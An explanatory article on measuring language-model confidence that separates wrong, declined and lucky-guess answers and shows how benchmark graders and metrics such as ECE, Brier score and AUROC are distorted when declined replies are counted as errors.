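# Telling wrong answers from declined and guessed answers when scoring a language model's confidence

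## What a reply can be: correct, wrong, declined or guessed

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. People ask these models factual questions, and developers test them on questions with known answers. A model may answer correctly, answer wrongly, or decline to answer, with a reply such as "I don't know". To help users judge how far to trust an answer, researchers also compute confidence scores, which estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. These scores are easy to misread when they lump together different kinds of reply. A wrong answer and a declined question both fail to supply the right answer, but they are evidence of different things, and a right answer may have been only a guess.

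In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts on 11 May 2025, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01 (day first). All three are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

Read together, those three replies look more like random guesses than a learned error, because a model that had firmly learned a false date would be expected to repeat it. Any one of them read alone would look like a fact the model had got wrong. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses to explain why guessing raises test scores. Over enough people, some guesses would therefore be correct, and a grader with an answer key would mark them the same as dates the model had learned.

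### Guesses and mistaken beliefs

Anyone with the answer key can tell whether a reply is correct, wrong or declined. They can't see whether the model guessed, since a guess can be correct or wrong. The tone of a reply does little to reveal a guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. DeepSeek began its reply with a cheerful "Of course!", but all three chatbots gave wrong expansions, each different from the others.

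An attempt is any reply that commits to an answer, right or wrong. A guess is an attempt made when the model's probability of being correct is below a threshold. The threshold has to be stated, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right is a guess under a 75% threshold but not under a 50% one. A lucky guess is a guess that turns out to be right. A mistaken belief is a wrong answer to which the model gave a high probability, so it is not a guess.

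One question can produce both lucky and unlucky guesses. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model that has to name the target of the drug sotorasib. Sometimes it answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, on identical instructions. The answer turns on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws by which the model picks its words. They keep such arbitrary errors apart from the errors a model makes consistently because its training text contained a common misconception. Crossing confidence with correctness gives four cases:

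| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Knowledge | Mistaken belief |
| **Low confidence** | Lucky guess | Unlucky guess |

Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley proposed the table in 1999 for physics students, according to *Confidence versus Performance as Indicator of the Presence of Alternative Conceptions* (Potgieter, Malatje and colleagues, 2010). Each student answered a multiple-choice question and then rated their certainty from 0 (a total guess) to 5, and anything above 2.5 counted as high. The aim was to distinguish students who lack a concept from those who firmly hold a wrong one, because they need different teaching.

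Drawing the line between high and low confidence is difficult. Potgieter and colleagues gave 20 mechanics questions to 33 students, who rated their confidence from 0 to 3. The average mark was 11.36 out of 20, yet 28 students had an average confidence above the midpoint of the scale. When people are this confident, a cut at the midpoint risks counting ordinary ignorance as misconception. The group found that a version of the 1999 method for whole classes led to inaccurate conclusions on raw scores, and worked properly only after they rescaled the marks and confidence ratings with a statistical model. The same problem arises with language models, because a researcher sees only a score that stands in for the model's true chance of being right, and errors in that score can put answers in the wrong cell.

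Mistaken beliefs do occur in language models, though "belief" is a loose word for them. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models gave wrong answers with high certainty even when other tests indicated that they had the correct knowledge. "Mistaken belief" therefore describes how sure the model was of the answer it gave, and does not imply that the right answer is missing from the model, which may well give it when the question is reworded.

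Terms in this field change meaning between papers. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by certainty and by whether the model holds the correct knowledge. Its "uninformed guess" is a wrong answer given with high certainty by a model that lacks the knowledge, which is a mistaken belief in the table above. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for an arbitrary wrong answer that may change on the next try, while Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for cases where the model gave a committed wrong answer to every rewording of the question they tested.

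Declined replies have no cell in the table because they contain no answer to mark. The line between declining and answering is not always clear, though. Kim and colleagues count both "I don't know" and hedged answers such as "I am not sure but maybe" as expressed uncertainty. A hedged reply that names a date is still an attempt in the sense used above, since a grader can mark the date right or wrong.

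### Putting a number on confidence

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* defines the log probability, or logprob, as the natural logarithm of that probability. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4o mini sorts news headlines by topic. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the token "Art" had a logprob of −0.028, a probability of 97.23%, and "Sports" had a logprob of −4.278, a probability of 1.39%. A blind guess at a birthday, with a probability of one in 365, would have a logprob of about −5.9.

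Most answers are several tokens long. An answer's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs, which is the same as multiplying their probabilities, so two tokens at 0.9 each give an answer with probability 0.81. Longer answers therefore tend to get lower probabilities, even when they are no less likely to be true.

The probability of an answer's tokens is not the probability that the answer is right. In the same guide, GPT-4o had to output "True" or "False" according to whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer a question. On two questions that the article only partly covered, it answered "False" with 99.14% probability and "True" with 99.59%. OpenAI concludes that such a figure measures certainty in the output, not whether the output is correct. A threshold on logprobs can still be useful for flagging guesses, but how useful has to be tested.

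Token probabilities are only one source of a confidence score. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers, group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and measure how widely the meanings vary. Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its own earlier answer and offers ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). P(True) combines asking with token probabilities. It asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

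### A hundred questions and two policies

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. On 50 easy ones, its best answer has a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those answers are right and 5 are wrong. On 50 hard ones, its best answer has a confidence of 0.2, and 10 are right and 40 are wrong. With any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.9, the table contains 45 pieces of knowledge, 5 mistaken beliefs, 10 lucky guesses and 40 unlucky guesses.

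This model is perfectly calibrated, because its answers at 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time and its answers at 0.2 are right 20% of the time. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) uses "calibration" to mean this match between a model's probability estimates and the actual chance that its answers are correct. A well-calibrated model can still have mistaken beliefs, since a model that is right nine times in ten when it is 90% sure must also be wrong once in ten.

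Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The example has an ECE of 0. If the model had answered only 35 of the easy questions correctly, the gap in their bin would be 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Since that bin holds half the answers, the ECE would be 0.1.

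AUROC measures how well the confidence score ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, there are 55 × 45 = 2,475 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 40 = 1,800 of them, and the two tie in 625. The AUROC is therefore (1,800 + 312.5) / 2,475, or about 0.85. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the model's confidences from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.99 and 0.98 would leave it at 0.85 but make the calibration much worse.

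So far the model has answered every question, which we call Policy A. Under Policy B, the same model answers the easy questions and declines the hard ones. Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts, and accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Coverage | Right among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 100% | 55% |
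| **Policy B** | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 50% | 90% |

The model has the same knowledge in both rows. Its accuracy is ten points higher under Policy A, entirely because of lucky guesses. Someone who looks only at the accuracy column would conclude that the model knows more under Policy A.

Real test results can look much like this. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. Coverage was therefore 97.4% for o4-mini and 36.8% for GPT-5-mini, and accuracy on attempted questions was about 21% and 43%. Unlike the invented example, which holds knowledge fixed, this compares two different models, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from differences in knowledge and some from which questions each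 attempted.

Kim and colleagues took questions that two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had failed to answer correctly, and tried each again in many wordings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the models expressed uncertainty at least once, and never answered correctly, on 2% of these questions. That figure rose to 32% when the researchers added an instruction inviting "I don't know". Because one uncertain reply among all the wordings was enough for a question to count, the increase exaggerates how often any single reply would change. Still, the added instruction made the models readier to decline without retraining.

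A confidence measure therefore has to assess separately how likely the answer is to be right and whether the model chose well between answering and declining. Policies A and B match on the first, because every best answer and its confidence are the same under both, but they differ entirely on the second.

Calibration alone cannot show whether a model chose well between answering and declining. Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which a model answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is zero even though all its answers are false. Counting errors is no better as a test of that choice, because a model that refuses every question makes no errors but also gives no answers (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026).

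The method in *I-CALM* (2026) shows whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong. It lets the model answer or decline, then makes it give its best guess after each declined reply. Under Policy B, the forced guesses on the hard questions would be 10 right and 40 wrong. Declining therefore intercepted 40 of the model's 45 wrong answers (89%) and withheld 10 of its 55 right ones (18%). A model that declined fifty questions at random would have the same coverage, but on average it would intercept only half its wrong answers and withhold half its right ones. Policy B is thus much better than chance at selecting which questions to decline. Whether avoiding forty wrong answers is worth giving up ten right ones depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

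## How graders and benchmarks count wrong and declined replies

To produce counts like those for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, researchers have to grade every reply. With thousands of replies, they usually have another language model do this. They give it the question, a reference answer and the reply, and it grades the reply as correct, incorrect or, if the model declined to answer, not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used this procedure when they introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, and later benchmarks have adapted it.

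### SimpleQA's three grades

Wei and colleagues designed the SimpleQA questions to be easy to grade. Human trainers wrote each one to have a single answer that would not change over time. For instance, a trainer had to ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, rather than just where they met. A second trainer answered every question independently, and the team kept only those on which the two agreed. To make the questions hard, the team let a trainer keep a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models got it wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore likely to be much higher than on the questions people ordinarily ask.

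The grader was a ChatGPT model prompted with rules and worked examples. A reply is "correct" if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. It is "not attempted" if it lacks the full reference answer but doesn't contradict it.

Grading declined replies separately changes how two models compare. GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% of the questions right and o1-mini got 8.1%, so their accuracy is about equal. But GPT-4o-mini declined only 0.9% of the questions, while o1-mini declined 28.5%. As a result, GPT-4o-mini got 90.5% wrong and o1-mini got 63.4% wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that o1-mini may decline more often because it uses its extra thinking time to recognise when it doesn't know the answer.

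### Hedged, partial and vague answers

Many replies fall between a plain answer and a plain "I don't know". The grader's prompt covers them mostly through one question, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children and has the reference answer "Malia and Sasha".

| What the reply amounts to | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct |
| Malia and Sasha, or perhaps Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect |
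| One child may be called James, but please check | Incorrect |
| Malia | Incorrect |
| He has two children; one is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| I don't know their exact names, but he has three children | Incorrect |
| I can't answer without searching the web, but he has two children | Not attempted |

The grader marks an answer right or wrong regardless of any doubt the reply expresses. That doubt would be useful to a person reading the reply, because it is a reason to check the answer. The grades don't record it, so nobody can tell from them whether a model hedges more often when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues would instead count some of these hedged replies as expressed uncertainty.

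Partial answers are harder to classify. "Malia" is graded incorrect and "one is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other" is graded not attempted, although both give the same half of the answer. This is probably because a bare name reads as the complete answer, which would mean that Obama has one child. The grade for the reply about three children is even odder. The model admits that it doesn't know the names, which are the requested answer, but the reply is graded incorrect because it gives the wrong number of children.

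A numerical answer has to match the reference to the reference's last significant figure. If the reference is 120k citations, 124k and 115k are correct because both round to 120k, while 113k and 100k are incorrect. "Around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. A model can therefore move an answer from wrong to not attempted by adding the word "around". The prompt isn't entirely consistent about significant figures, since another of its examples accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres.

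"Not attempted" is a wider category than "declined". It includes replies that say "I don't know", as well as replies that ask for more context, give a vague range or tell the user to search the web. The not-attempted rate is therefore probably higher than the rate at which a model admits ignorance.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Google later built SimpleQA Verified, a smaller version with 1,000 questions. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of a public collection of benchmark code, lists the faults Google wanted to fix in the original: some reference answers were wrong, many questions were near-duplicates, and the set leaned towards certain topics and a narrow range of source documents. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Google removed very similar questions, balanced the topics and corrected the answer key. It also filtered part of the set to be difficult for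 newer models and wrote its own grading prompt, but kept the same three grades.

Corrections to the answer key matter for measuring confidence. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the original questions and, from the disagreements, estimated that about 3% of the questions were flawed. Some were ambiguous, some had reputable sources that contradicted each other, and some had more than one right answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so either year is correct. On a question like that, a model can give a true answer with high confidence and still be marked "incorrect", just as it would be for a mistaken belief.

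A 3% error rate in the questions matters little for a model that gets most of them wrong, but it matters more for a careful model. Policy B in the running example attempts 50 questions and gets 5 wrong. If 3% of those 50 questions were faulty, one or two of its five apparent mistaken beliefs could be errors in the answer key instead.

The grading seems to reproduce well when the settings match. GPT-5-nano got 10.8% of the SimpleQA Verified questions right when Inspect Evals ran it, compared with 10.2% in Google's paper, and attempted 42.2% in both. A tighter output limit of 2,048 tokens lowered its accuracy, so a low score can come from the test settings as well as from what the model knows.

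### How often graders are wrong

Wei and colleagues informally checked their grader by reading 300 replies, 100 from each grade, and disagreed with it on two. Their test with the third trainer suggests that the grader errs more often. It marked 56 of that trainer's 1,000 answers incorrect, but 15 of the 56 were right. Those 15 were only 1.5% of all the answers, but over a quarter of the supposed errors. As models get better at answering or at declining, they give fewer wrong answers, so the grader's own mistakes may make up a larger share of the answers it marks incorrect.

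Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a fuller audit on replies from 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. All came from small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon compared three graders. Two were language models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, both using Kalai and colleagues' version of the SimpleQA prompt. The third was a fixed rule. It counts a reply as declined if the first sentence contains a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "abstain". Otherwise, it counts the reply as correct if it contains the reference answer or an accepted variant, and wrong if it doesn't.

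To judge the graders, Moon labelled 300 replies by hand without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them. A Claude model labelled the same replies separately and agreed with Moon on 97.3% of them. Moon then settled the eight disagreements. The table gives each grader's agreement with the final labels.

| Grader | 240 random replies | 60 replies on which Qwen3-30B and the rule disagreed |
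|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-30B** | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| **First-sentence rule** | 83.8% | 10.0% |

Moon chose the 60 replies because they were disputed, so the right-hand column shows which grader to believe when they conflict, not their usual error rates. On that evidence, the language models are much better graders than the rule, though they are still weaker on awkward replies. In a second audit of 100 replies, half of them from kinds known to be hard, Qwen3-30B matched the final labels on 89% and the rule matched them on 52%.

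The rule does badly partly because many declined replies don't begin by declining. By Qwen3-30B's count, 12.7% of replies were declined and said so in the first sentence, and another 7.7% were declined but didn't say so there, which means about 38% of declined replies lacked an opening refusal. For three of the four model families, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all declined replies lacked one. Some of these replies may have admitted ignorance later, and others may only have failed to name an answer, since SimpleQA's third grade covers both. The rule marks such replies wrong because it finds no refusal at the start and no right answer anywhere.

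The opposite mistake happens too. In Moon's figures for the released version of OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3-30B counted 702 of 1,000 replies as declined and the rule counted 623. Although these totals are close, the two graders disagreed about 207 individual replies. Qwen3-30B counted 143 of them as declined where the rule counted an attempt. In the other 64, the first sentence contained a phrase like "not sure", but Qwen3-30B counted the reply as an answer. When Moon told the model never to abstain, it got only 18% of the 143 questions right, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge to answer most of them.

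These percentages may not hold in other settings. Moon prompted the models to abstain when their probability of being correct was below a stated level, and the 240 random replies all came from one such prompt. Large commercial chatbots may also phrase their refusals differently. But the count of declined replies depends on the grader in other settings too, sometimes heavily. For one reasoning model, the two ways of counting gave abstention rates of 20% and 1%. Moon recommends that researchers state which method they used and check important comparisons with a second one.

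### Telling the model to guess

A benchmark can also try to prevent declined replies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, does this with SimpleQA Verified. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has added a few lines to each question, beginning "This is a guessing game, not a test", to tell the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know". It chose this wording after testing nine candidates and the bare question on 12 models.

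Epoch AI added lines to the bare question because models differed widely in how often they declined to answer it. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, so it could not have scored above 18%, however much it knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With the new lines, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% among the models Epoch AI retested, and it retired the old scores. Epoch AI reports only the share of questions answered correctly, whereas Google combines that share with accuracy on attempted questions in a single score.

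Epoch AI's score therefore measures how often a model's best guess is right, including lucky guesses. In the running example, Policies A and B would both get 55 right and 45 wrong. The score is a fairer way to compare what two models know than ordinary accuracy, which favours Policy A. Forced guesses can also help test a confidence score, because each guess can be marked right or wrong, even on questions the model would normally decline.

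The forced guesses hide how well the model chose which questions to answer under Policy B, and so how far a user could have trusted the answers it gave. The wrong answers in Epoch AI's test are also weak evidence of how often a model misleads users, because Epoch AI asked for guesses and users mostly don't.

### Three things called a hallucination rate

When a benchmark allows declined replies, people often summarize its results with a "hallucination rate". The numerator is always the number of wrong answers, but the denominator may be all questions, only attempted questions, or only questions the model did not get right. The table shows each version of the rate for the running example and for two models from Wei and colleagues' original results. Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of questions right, got 19.6% wrong and declined 75.3%. GPT-4o-mini's results were given earlier.

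| | Policy A | Policy B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong ÷ all questions** | 45% | 5% | 90.5% | 19.6% |
| **Wrong ÷ attempts** | 45% | 10% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| **Wrong ÷ (wrong + declined)** | 100% | 9% | 99.0% | 20.7% |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions gives the chance that asking a question produces a false answer. Dividing it by the number of attempts gives the chance that an answer the model has offered is false, which is what a user reading that answer needs to know. Dividing it by the total of wrong and declined replies gives a less familiar rate, which is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

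The three versions of the rate are close together for Policy B but not for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku's rate is only about 20% on the first and third versions, even though nearly four in five of the answers it gave were wrong. Its rate on the third version is low because it declined so many questions.

Policy A shows a different quirk of the third version. A model that never declines always scores 100%, whether it gets 45 answers out of 100 wrong or only one.

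### AA-Omniscience and its current leaders

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the third version in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presented the original benchmark, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000. Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that were too easy for models and the 600 it had already published, fixed some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones.

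Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses GPT-5.6 Luna to grade each reply as correct, partial, incorrect or not attempted. It reports three main figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and not-attempted ones. The Net Score runs from −100 to 100 and is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a declined question counts as zero.

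Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum setting, has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a Net Score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest Net Score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

The remaining figures for the first two models can be calculated approximately from these. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong (68 − 46 = 22). The share it did not get right was 32%, so its hallucination rate is about 69% (22 ÷ 32). For Gemini 4 Carbon, let *a* be the share it got right. Its share of wrong answers is then 0.11 × (1 − *a*), and its Net Score is *a* − 0.11 × (1 − *a*) = 0.54, so *a* is about 0.59.

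| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 68% | about 59% |
| **Wrong** | about 22% | about 5% |
| **Declined or partial** | about 10% | about 37% |
| **Net Score** | 46 | 54 |
| **Wrong ÷ all not right** | about 69% | 11% |
| **Wrong ÷ (right + wrong)** | about 24% | about 7% |

A model can therefore have both the best accuracy in the field and a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 knows or guesses more of the answers than its rivals, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one 69% of the time. About a quarter of its full answers to a deliberately difficult set of questions were wrong, so the 69% rate is not the share of its answers that are false. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gets about 9 more questions right in every hundred and about 17 more wrong.

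Some of the gap can also come from the fraction itself, which leaves out the questions a model gets right. The rate for a very knowledgeable model is therefore based on few questions. Suppose two models each give 9 wrong answers to 100 questions. The first gets 90 right and declines 1, so its hallucination rate is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. The second gets 10 right and declines 81, so its rate is 9 ÷ 90, or 10%. The first model's rate is nine times higher, even though its answers are far more reliable, with 9 wrong out of 99 compared with 9 out of 19 for the second.

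The rate includes both mistaken beliefs and unlucky guesses, so it is broader than Artificial Analysis's description of it as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined or admitted that it didn't know. Policy B's five wrong answers are mistaken beliefs. Each had a confidence of 0.9, and declining at that confidence would also have discarded 45 right answers. Policy A's ten lucky guesses don't enter the rate, because the grader marked them correct.

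When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, the most accurate models already tended to guess rather than decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, under 30%. All but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and even the best scored only slightly above 0. The top score is now 54. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the newer questions are harder for most models, so an easier test can't explain the increase.

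Artificial Analysis also includes the results in the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. By the figures above, Claude Fable 5.1 would get about 8.4 of those 15 points and Gemini 4 Carbon about 10.3. Keeping the two parts separate shows readers where the points came from, which a single accuracy figure would not.

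### Refusals on safety grounds

A model may also withhold an answer that it knows. If someone asks for the boiling point of a nerve agent, the model may know the figure but refuse because its developer trained it not to help with chemical weapons. The refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, but under SimpleQA's definitions it would count as not attempted, because the reply contains no answer and doesn't contradict the reference answer.

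Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes abstentions from refusals. A model abstains for lack of knowledge when its calibrated confidence falls below a threshold, and refuses on safety grounds when a policy rules out the answer it would otherwise have given. Ravikumar argues that safety benchmarks should score refusals, because including them in a capability test would distort the results. The paper proposes this way of scoring but does not measure how often the two are mixed up.

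In the running example, suppose that under Policy B the model also refuses ten of the fifty easy questions on safety grounds, and that it would have got nine of them right and one wrong. It then has 36 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 60 not attempted. Its accuracy falls from 45% to 36%, and its hallucination rate, by AA-Omniscience's formula, falls from 9.1% to 6.3%. This makes the model look less knowledgeable and better at declining when it would be wrong, although its knowledge and its judgement of its own ignorance have not changed.

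On SimpleQA the effect is probably small, since few people would consider questions about television shows and award winners dangerous. AA-Omniscience covers health, law and software, where refusals seem more likely. Artificial Analysis says that a model may lose points when every available provider blocks a question, but it considers this loss immaterial. That applies only to questions that get no reply. When the model itself writes a refusal, none of the benchmark's four grades distinguishes it from "I don't know".

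## What goes wrong when declined replies enter a confidence measure as errors

A researcher can score confidence in every reply using the probability the model gave to the reply's tokens. For an answer, that probability is some evidence of whether the answer is right, though it is unreliable. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, points out that a model that has gone wrong in its reasoning may still give a very high probability to the answer that follows from it. If the reply is "I don't know", the probability reflects only how likely the model was to decline.

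A calibration measure needs a confidence and a mark for each reply, so a researcher who includes declined replies has to supply both for them. Suppose the model gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.95. The researcher enters 0.95 as the confidence and marks the reply wrong because it doesn't contain the reference answer. The entry is then the same as one for a mistaken belief held with 0.95 confidence, and the higher the probability the model gives to declining, the larger the recorded error.

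### Three codings of the same hundred questions

Under Policy B in the running example, the model answers 50 easy questions with a confidence of 0.9 and declines 50 hard ones. Suppose it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.95 each time it declines. It still has a best answer to each hard question, with a confidence of 0.2, but a researcher has to ask for those answers to see them.

The Brier score is useful here alongside ECE and AUROC. It goes back to a method for checking weather forecasts in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For language models, researchers usually write it as

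Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

where *N* is the number of answers, *c* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. An answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that put 0.5 on everything would score 0.25.

If the researcher makes the model answer all 100 questions, the easy ones add 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.5 and the hard ones add 10 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04 = 8. The Brier score is 12.5 / 100 = 0.125. If the researcher drops the declined questions, the score is 4.5 / 50 = 0.09. If the researcher codes them as wrong answers at 0.95 confidence, they add 50 × 0.9025 = 45.125, and the score is 49.625 / 100, or about 0.496.

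| What the researcher does with the 50 declined questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gets a forced answer to each** | 0 | 0.125 | 0.85 |
| **Drops them** | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| **Codes them as wrong at 0.95** | 0.475 | 0.496 | 0.05 |

The ECE in the bottom row comes entirely from the declined replies, which make up half the data. Their average confidence is 0.95 and none of them counts as right, so their gap is 0.95. For AUROC, the 45 right answers and 55 apparent errors form 2,475 pairs. No right answer scores higher than any apparent error, but 225 pairs are ties between right and wrong answers at 0.9. Each tie counts as half a pair, so the AUROC is 112.5 / 2,475, or 0.05.

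The model's confidence in its actual answers is perfectly calibrated, and it declined the half of the test that it should have. Yet the scores in the bottom row suggest a very overconfident model whose confidence ranks answers almost backwards. The AUROC is also unstable. If the model gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.95, every right answer would outrank every declined reply, and the AUROC would jump from 0.05 to 0.95, even though the model's answers would be the same.

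Giving declined replies a different confidence value doesn't fix the problem. If the researcher codes them as wrong with zero confidence, Policy B gets a Brier score of 0.045, far better than the 0.125 for its answers alone, and a model that declined every question would get a perfect 0. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four-option questions, gives each refusal a confidence of 25%, the chance that a blind guess is right. That is reasonable for a model that has no idea of the answer, but most refusals in the test came from questions that asked models to look up words in a text, and most of those refusals were about copyright. A model that won't reproduce a passage may still know what it says.

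### When the model picks its own test

Dropping the declined questions avoids inventing a confidence for them, and researchers sometimes do it for lack of a better rule. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) dropped a few multiple-choice replies that put zero confidence on every option, because its registered plan had no procedure for such cases. Dropping so few replies probably has a negligible effect, but dropping the declined questions under Policy B would remove half the test.

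Which half of the questions remains also depends on the model's confidence, because it declined the ones it was most likely to get wrong. The Brier score improves from 0.125 to 0.09 because the remaining questions are easier, even though no confidence has become more accurate. AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.50 because all 50 remaining answers have a confidence of 0.9, so every right answer ties with every wrong one.

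A model that instead declines 50 questions at random keeps, on average, 25 easy questions and 25 hard ones, so its AUROC on the questions it answers stays at about 0.85. That is higher than the AUROC of the model that declines well.

A zero ECE doesn't correct this impression. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses AUROC as well as ECE because a model can reach zero ECE by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Such a model is calibrated, but no one can use its confidence to choose between two answers. Once the declined questions are removed, Policy B looks just like that model.

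Statisticians would recognise the declined questions as missing data. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) takes this approach to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. It distinguishes a classifier's score on the inputs it accepts from its "counterfactual score", the score it would get if it could not abstain. The two agree in general only if the classifier abstains at random, which would defeat the purpose of abstaining. Policy B scores 90% on the questions it answers and 55% on all questions. A researcher who saw only the answered questions could conclude only that the score on all questions lies between 45%, if every hidden answer is wrong, and 95%, if every one is right.

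This also makes it hard to compare models. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first gets 4.95% right and 0.05% wrong, and the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. A researcher can't tell from these figures which model is better at recognising its own mistakes, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

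Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks count correct, wrong and declined replies separately and apply a calibration score only to the answers a model commits to. That score has the selection problem just described, so readers need to know how often each model abstains to interpret it. Ravikumar asks benchmarks to report that rate too.

### Getting an answer to every question

The most direct remedy is to make the model answer every question and compute the confidence measures on those answers. When the model declines, *I-CALM* asks for a best guess and for the model's confidence in that guess, but not for its confidence in "I don't know". The researcher therefore never has to treat the probability of declining as the probability of being right.

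*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* takes another approach. It asks a model for its best short answer to each question, and a separate scoring step then releases or withholds that answer. The study compares several scoring methods that release different answers, but it computes AUROC and the Brier score on the same candidate answers for every method, so no method benefits from picking easier questions. It excludes candidates in which the model declined anyway, so a little of the selection problem can remain.

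Forcing the model to answer requires extra queries and works only if the model complies. Like Epoch AI's guessing prompt, it also hides how well the model chose which questions to decline, so a researcher has to measure that separately.

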